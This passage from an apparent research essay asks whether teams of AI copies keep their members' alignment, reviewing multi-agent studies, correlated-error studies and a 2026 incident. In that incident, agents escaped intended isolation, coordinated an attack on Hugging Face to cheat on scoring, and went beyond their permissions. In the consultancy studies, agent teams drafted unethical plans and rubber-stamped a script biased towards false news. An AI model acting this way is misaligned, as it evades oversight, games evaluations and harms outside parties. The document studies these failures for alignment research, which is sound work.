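The proof requires that whenever the plan can be improved, at least one agent can improve it alone. It therefore doesn't cover cases where two parts have to change together, such as two pieces of software whose shared interface is wrong. Even in the routing task, six runs ended with a plan that was within 3 points of the best one but could be improved only if two agents changed their routes at the same time.

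### Success and the team's aims

Splitting has worked best when someone already knew how to divide the task and a program could check the result. The algorithmic puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi had known solutions, and the routing coordinator could calculate exactly how good any plan was. When it combined the agents' changes without first checking them this way, the plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map and 37 of 148 on the second. Splitting worked less well for film reviews, long novels and unfamiliar code because the small pieces left out context that workers needed. A city's transit plan has the same difficulty, and no program can calculate its true value.

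These experiments mostly measure whether a team succeeds, and give little evidence about whether it keeps its members' aims. In most of them, no member had any reason to work against the task, so a high success rate can't show how a team would cope with a member that did.

Ought's film-review experiment is a partial exception, because the experts argued for false claims about half the time. Judges who saw one step at a time often missed the flaw in these arguments, although every judge was trying to get the answer right. The routing team without shared information also ended with a result that none of its agents was trying to produce. Each agent pursued a goal that covered only its own robots, though none was misaligned in the sense of aiming for collisions.

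## How groups of aligned models behave together

A more direct way to test whether a team keeps its members' aims is to give the same task to one model and to a team of its copies, then score how each behaves as well as whether it succeeds. If step 2 of Christiano's induction is right, a model that behaves well alone should also behave well in a team.

### One model and a company of copies

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared AI organizations with individual agents on 12 tasks in which a business can improve its results by acting less ethically. Ten tasks ask a consultancy for a business plan. Each resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action over harmful conduct, such as discriminatory lending. The other two tasks ask for software. One program must recommend news articles that attract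 as many views as possible, and false stories get more views on average. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

In the consultancy, every agent is a copy of the same model with a different role, such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern. The agents email one another, and a communication director writes the final plan. The single model receives a list of these roles and simulates their discussion. In the software team, a project manager splits the work among coding agents, which must approve one another's code.

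Most of the experiments used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published set of principles. A grading model scored each business plan against eight criteria adapted from those principles, such as dignity and non-discrimination. For the software, the researchers measured the share of recommended articles that were false and the share of sepsis cases that the program missed. The single model's scores on the same tasks serve as the standard of good conduct. That model saw the whole task, so its scores don't measure how a copy behaves when it receives only one part.

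One client is a bank that earns the most from poorer households and some minority communities, because these customers often extend their loans or pay late fees. The bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. In one run, a single Claude Opus 4.1 refused to help target these customers and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team of agents proposed targeting zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and planned paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

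The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than the single model on average, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | −48.3 | −4.5 | +55.0 | +6.2 |
| News recommendations | −14.2 | −14.2 | +8.7 | +9.8 |
| Sepsis treatment | −15.4 | −0.7 | +16.3 | +1.3 |

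With Opus 4.1, the teams achieved better business results but behaved less ethically than single models on all three kinds of task. Single models refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but 78 per cent of the ethics gap on the business plans remained after the researchers removed every refusal. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which system had written them also judged the teams' plans less ethical, by 34 points compared with the grading model's 43. Their scores reflect ordinary moral judgment rather than expert opinion.

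Opus 4.5 teams behaved almost as well as the single model on the business plans and the sepsis task, although a few teams still wrote plans with very low ethics scores. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between the single model and the team stayed the same. Better training for the individual model can therefore improve the team's conduct, but not reliably.

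The team lost most of its business advantage where the ethics gap nearly disappeared. The tasks make business and ethical goals conflict, so a team that stops cutting corners loses whatever it gained by doing so. We therefore can't learn from this experiment whether a team could become more capable than its members and remain aligned, as amplification requires.

The pattern also varies between models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification, teams and single models differed in only some scenarios.

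How a team was organised mattered less. Across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, hierarchies, which most resemble an amplification tree, scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value. The researchers also told some agents to ignore ethics. Adding even a few of them to a well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business value. This fits Christiano's concern that a few bad members could spoil a team's work, although the consultancies did not use the kind of vote he proposed to contain such members.

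### How a team loses its members' scruples

The transcripts suggest that lost context was a major cause. When a manager splits up a task, each agent learns what it has to produce, but constraints that the manager doesn't write down tend to get lost. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents working on financial projections or web searches did not. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model's predictions without them.

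Yudkowsky had predicted this weakness when he argued that an agent's good intentions can affect only what it understands. An amplification tree might be more prone to it than a consultancy, because security amplification deliberately limits what each copy sees. The person at the top could attach a list of constraints to every sub-question, but the list would prevent only harms that someone had thought of in advance.

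Even when an agent noticed a problem, its objection often had no effect. Agents ignored emails about ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the colleagues who had sent them. Agents who refused to take part dropped out in the same way, and the others finished the plan. A team that works like this can be much less likely to refuse than its members. If each of ten agents independently refused half the time and the rest carried on without them, the whole team would refuse on average once in 1,024 tasks.

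Reviewers also deferred to one another. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote an evaluation script that favoured false stories as much as possible, then asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it without comment, despite having written a more balanced program itself. In the consultancies, agents that recognised a proposal as unethical often added caveats but left it in place. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to training that makes models helpful. An agent that would refuse a harmful request from a user may go along with the same idea when another agent proposes it. Christiano's corrigible copies could have the same problem, since most of them would cooperate with another copy rather than with the person at the top.

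Shen and colleagues also suggest that each agent assumed someone else would deal with the ethics. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which builds on their study, concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent this. In an amplification tree, one person or model already has that authority at each node. But the person at the top may still approve a harmful plan because the summaries don't mention the harm.

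Asking agents who was responsible is an unreliable way to confirm that divided responsibility causes bad conduct. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made risky decisions in pairs and moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people do. But their statements about who was responsible had little connection with how they compromised. A more reliable test would change which agent has the final say and measure whether the team's conduct changes.

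### Moral judgments that shift in discussion

A group can also change its members' judgments when everyone has the same information. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The copies all saw the full dilemma and had no special roles. They discussed it for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment, then each privately rated how acceptable the proposed action was, from 1 to 7.

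Groups were more willing than single models to harm one person directly for the benefit of others, for example by pushing someone to their death to save five people. Working in a group raised the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 80 per cent, but made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. The shift appeared in all six models, though in GPT-4.1 it was significant only for groups of three. It was largest in Gemma 3, where the odds rose about fivefold.

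Conformity alone can't explain the shift. Copies of one model start with the same range of opinions, so if they had only moved toward the group's average, their average rating would have stayed the same. Psychologists have found a similar shift in groups of people, and one study traced it to greater sensitivity to consequences. The cause in models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that, with all the models combined, groups showed more equal concern for everyone affected, but they found no significant increase in any individual model. Five of the six models did become significantly more willing to use direct harm as a means.

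Philosophers disagree about which answers to these dilemmas are right, so the study has no standard of good conduct, and a higher rating isn't necessarily worse. The results do show that we can't assume a group will endorse the same actions as a single copy.

In the votes Christiano proposes, the agents discuss their proposals before voting, and the next model would learn any shift in values that the discussion caused.

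### Mistakes that models share

Review by other agents can't catch a mistake they would all make. In the earlier example of voting in a tree, the result was reliable only if less than about 1 per cent of failures were shared. Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest that real models share a far larger fraction than this.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Some of this agreement may come from especially tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key.

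Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that mixes models to avoid shared mistakes may therefore become less diverse as the models improve.

For a vote, it also matters how often the models are wrong on the same questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by calculating how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two models each get 10 questions wrong, five of which are the same, and they give the same wrong answer to four of those five. They agree 80 per cent of the time by the measure that Kim and colleagues use (four out of five), but only 27 per cent by this broader measure (four out of 15).

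A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models each made independent errors on 16 per cent of questions, a majority would be wrong on only about one question in 1,000. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

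Giving more weight to confident models may not solve this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. Models from the two companies sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. All four models got six of the questions wrong. The sample is small, and some of the overlap could be due to chance.

Shared mistakes also affect supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. An amplified team has to judge a successor that is slightly more capable than any of its members, so it could approve errors that the successor shares with the team and mark down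 some of the successor's improvements.

These studies measure shared gaps in knowledge, such as mistakes about the law, not shared bad aims. They also compare different models, whereas the assistants in an amplified team are copies of one model and probably share more mistakes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked together in a way that their developer, OpenAI, had not intended. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber-security skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR found that about 95 per cent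 of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how OpenAI scored the tasks so they could cheat. They often recognised that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do. At least one refused to take part for ethical reasons, but more than 90 per cent of the agents already using the message board soon joined. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have.

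As in the simulated consultancies, the agents readily helped one another, and individual objections rarely changed what the group did. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took on work that other agents assigned.

The incident is weak evidence about amplification, because nobody had shown that these agents were individually aligned. Many were already looking for ways to cheat before they found one another, and this search often led them to the message board. They were also a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, and may have been more inclined to cheat than the rest. We don't know what the same agents would have done alone.

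No trusted person or model directed the agents' work, so they did not form an amplification tree either. The details are uncertain because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it warns that those agents made mistakes. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

### What a test of amplification would hold fixed

Very little of this evidence tests amplification as Christiano and colleagues proposed it. None of these groups had a trusted person, or a model trained to imitate one, who split each question and combined the answers. The researchers also did not train a new model on a group's answers and build the next group from copies of it. The consultancies come closest because their managers divided up the work, but their agents could email one another freely and decide whom to ignore.

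A proper test would first confirm that the model behaves well alone, both on whole tasks and on the narrow sub-questions it would receive in a tree. Researchers would then compare the model with a tree of its own copies. To ensure that only the arrangement of the copies differed, they would give both the same tasks, ethical instructions, background information, tools and total computing power, and have the same person, or the same imitation of that person, direct the work.

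Some tasks should reward good work without requiring bad conduct, so that a tree could outperform the model while behaving just as well. Experts with plenty of time could score the results, counting refusals separately. If the tree behaved worse, the researchers could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They might show every copy the whole task to test for lost context, or replace some copies with a different model to test for shared blind spots.

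They would also need to train a new model on the tree's answers and repeat the comparison over several rounds, to see whether later rounds correct or worsen any loss of good conduct.
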